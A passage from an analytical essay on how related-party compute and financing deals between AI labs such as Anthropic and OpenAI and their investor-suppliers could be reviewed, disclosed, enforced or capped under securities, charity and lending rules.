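Non-voting shares are a gap in the SEC and Nasdaq rules, but closing it wouldn't make Amazon a controller of Anthropic. Amazon probably isn't one, because it can't elect or remove Anthropic's directors, who are free to turn down its offers. Less also goes undisclosed because of the gap than one might expect. Anthropic's prospectus gives the minimum payments and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, which creates conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

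But suppliers can have influence without votes. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, which keep a fee. At that share, marketplace sales would have been about $7.5 billion of the third quarter's $17.0 billion in revenue, and each percentage point on the fee would cost Anthropic about $75 million a quarter. A board that checked only what Anthropic paid for chips would miss an overcharge in these fees. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

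The SEC could close most of the gap by treating any holder of more than 5% of a company's total equity as a related person, whether or not the shares carry votes. It would also have to count convertible notes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that if Google's latest purchase would take it over an ownership limit, Google could buy fewer shares and invest the rest of the money through a note.

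A share-ownership threshold would still miss financing like Broadcom's notes for rent. Accounting rules on related parties use a broader test, which can cover anyone with significant influence over a company's policies. A lab that adopted the nonprofit procedure could use a simpler test and apply the procedure to every supplier that makes its financing conditional on a purchase from it.

### Who could make the procedure binding

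A for-profit lab that adopts the procedure needs a penalty to take the place of the tax, and someone willing to impose it.

The lab could write the procedure into its charter or bylaws. Shareholders could then sue if directors ignored it. Section 144 protects deals against claims about conflicts, so it shouldn't block a claim that the company broke its own rules. The lab also needs a clause in the compute contract, because a charter doesn't by itself make an outside supplier return money.

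Such a clause could say that if an arbitrator finds the price too high, the supplier must repay the excess plus 25%. The lab would have to prove that the price was excessive if it had followed the three steps; otherwise, the supplier would have to prove that the price was fair. In the chip case, the supplier would risk $12.5 million, so it would want the lab's directors to do their work properly. The lab's managers might be reluctant to bring a claim against their own investor, so at Anthropic, the contract could let the trust bring it instead.

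The rule's strength also depends on who can repeal it. In Delaware, a charter amendment needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so at Anthropic the trust's directors and the founders would ordinarily both have to agree to remove a charter clause. Requiring the trust's consent to any change could make the clause stronger still. In October, before the offering, Anthropic's charter similarly protected the trust's own special share, as loops describes. But if the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz thinks, no clause that depends on the trust is completely safe.

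State attorneys general could require the procedure at OpenAI. The 2025 agreements don't require OpenAI's audit committee to compare suppliers' prices or send its records to anyone. California's attorney general could ask for both, and offer to presume that a contract is fair if the committee does them. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could sue, and the remedy could include returning money to the charity.

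The attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed to the restructuring, but they still have some. According to Aguilar and Bracy, California's approval depended on binding commitments, and the attorney general's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy also complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value, and they think a court could order the company to give it more equity. Delaware's attorney general did have a financial adviser, so officials weren't relying only on OpenAI's figures. But a published appraisal would have made the result much easier to defend, and one would do the same for a $20 billion chip contract.

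A Nasdaq listing rule would cover every lab that sells shares on the exchange. Nasdaq could extend Rule 5630 to large non-voting shareholders and require comparable prices, with the SEC's approval. But delisting is a poor sanction because it hurts the shareholders who have already lost money from the overcharge. Nasdaq also competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings, so it has little reason to act first. The SEC could impose one rule on both exchanges, but Aguilar and Bracy note that it has proposed less disclosure for the most valuable companies going public. Neither rule would cover OpenAI for now, because it has put off its offering until at least 2027.

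Lenders may be the most practical enforcers. Bonds from riskier companies often include a promise that deals with affiliates will be on market terms. Disinterested directors have to approve deals above a set amount, and deals above a larger amount often also need an opinion from an independent firm. This procedure is close to the nonprofit one, and bondholders can demand early repayment if the company breaks the promise. The definition of an affiliate usually depends on control, so a lab's lenders would have to add its investor-suppliers by name. But lenders care about getting their money back, and may not mind an overcharge that the lab can easily afford.

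An investor could impose the same condition when it buys shares, and withhold the next instalment if the lab breaks it. Anthropic's latest private investors are unlikely to ask for this, because all seven buyers in the $26.0 billion private placement alongside its public offering were companies that supply it, Cape Fear Advisors report.

Congress could copy section 4958 and tax a supplier that overcharges a lab it partly owns. The presumption would then work as it does for nonprofits. But this would be hard to justify. The government has a reason to regulate nonprofits and banks because it gives nonprofits tax exemptions and insures bank deposits, whereas an overcharge at Anthropic is mainly a loss for its shareholders, who chose to invest and can sue. The case would be stronger for a lab that received large public subsidies. For OpenAI, it might be enough for the Treasury to rewrite its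 definition of control so that section 4958 clearly covers OpenAI Group and all its subsidiaries.

### A ban or a limit on size

Some people would rather ban these contracts than review them. Congress chose a ban for private foundations, whose insiders generally can't sell to them even at a fair price. A ban doesn't require anyone to find comparable prices, so the IRS would not have had to argue about a 0.25 revenue ratio in the Caracci case. A ban would also address a lab's dependence on competitors, which can remain a problem even when the lab pays the market price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other companies they have invested in.

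The main objection is that labs can't replace this capacity. Related parties reportedly supply most of the computing behind OpenAI's products, so a ban on buying from them could shut down most of those products. A ban on buying from any shareholder would now leave Anthropic with almost no one to buy from. The suppliers that bought its shares in November include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design chips, TSMC, which makes them, and Micron, which makes memory.

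A cap would be less drastic. With percentages borrowed from the banking rules, Anthropic could commit no more than 10% of its computing and infrastructure spending to any one investor-supplier and 20% to all of them combined. Its total commitments are $895.4 billion.

| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Share of the total | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 13.5% | $31.8 billion |
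| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 12.3% | $20.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 5.0% | None |
| All three | $276.2 billion | 30.8% | $97.1 billion |

Anthropic would have to move $97.1 billion of spending elsewhere. If other suppliers charged 10% more, the cap would cost it $9.7 billion, a thousand times the overcharge in the chip case. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a commitment. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's first filing. If only those leases counted, the cap for all three suppliers would be $83 billion instead of $179 billion.

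A ban or cap saves the lab money only when the affiliated supplier charges more than others would. If the board has good comparable prices, it can spot the overcharge and refuse the contract without a ban. A ban is therefore most useful when there are no good comparables, as with chips that only the supplier makes. But those chips are also among the hardest purchases to replace, because the lab would have to rewrite its software for different ones.

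Narrower bans would do much less harm. A lab could refuse to buy from companies in which its chief executive or directors own more than a trivial stake. OpenAI can buy electricity from many companies other than Helion, and an executive who wants the lab to be able to buy from Helion can sell their shares. The lab would occasionally lose a good supplier this way. Cerebras might have been one, though its shareholders at OpenAI could also have sold their shares.

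A lab could also bar suppliers from buying its shares as part of a compute contract. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The company itself sold about 1.103 billion of them, raising $91.6 billion before fees. The suppliers' $26.0 billion was about 22% of what it raised from the offering and the placement together. Anthropic could probably have managed with less of their money, but a lab with less access to the stock market might not.

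The placement also shows a way to avoid such a ban. The suppliers agreed to pay whatever price the public offering set, so they couldn't offer Anthropic an inflated share price in return for an expensive contract. The board could then judge the price of the chips without valuing the shares.
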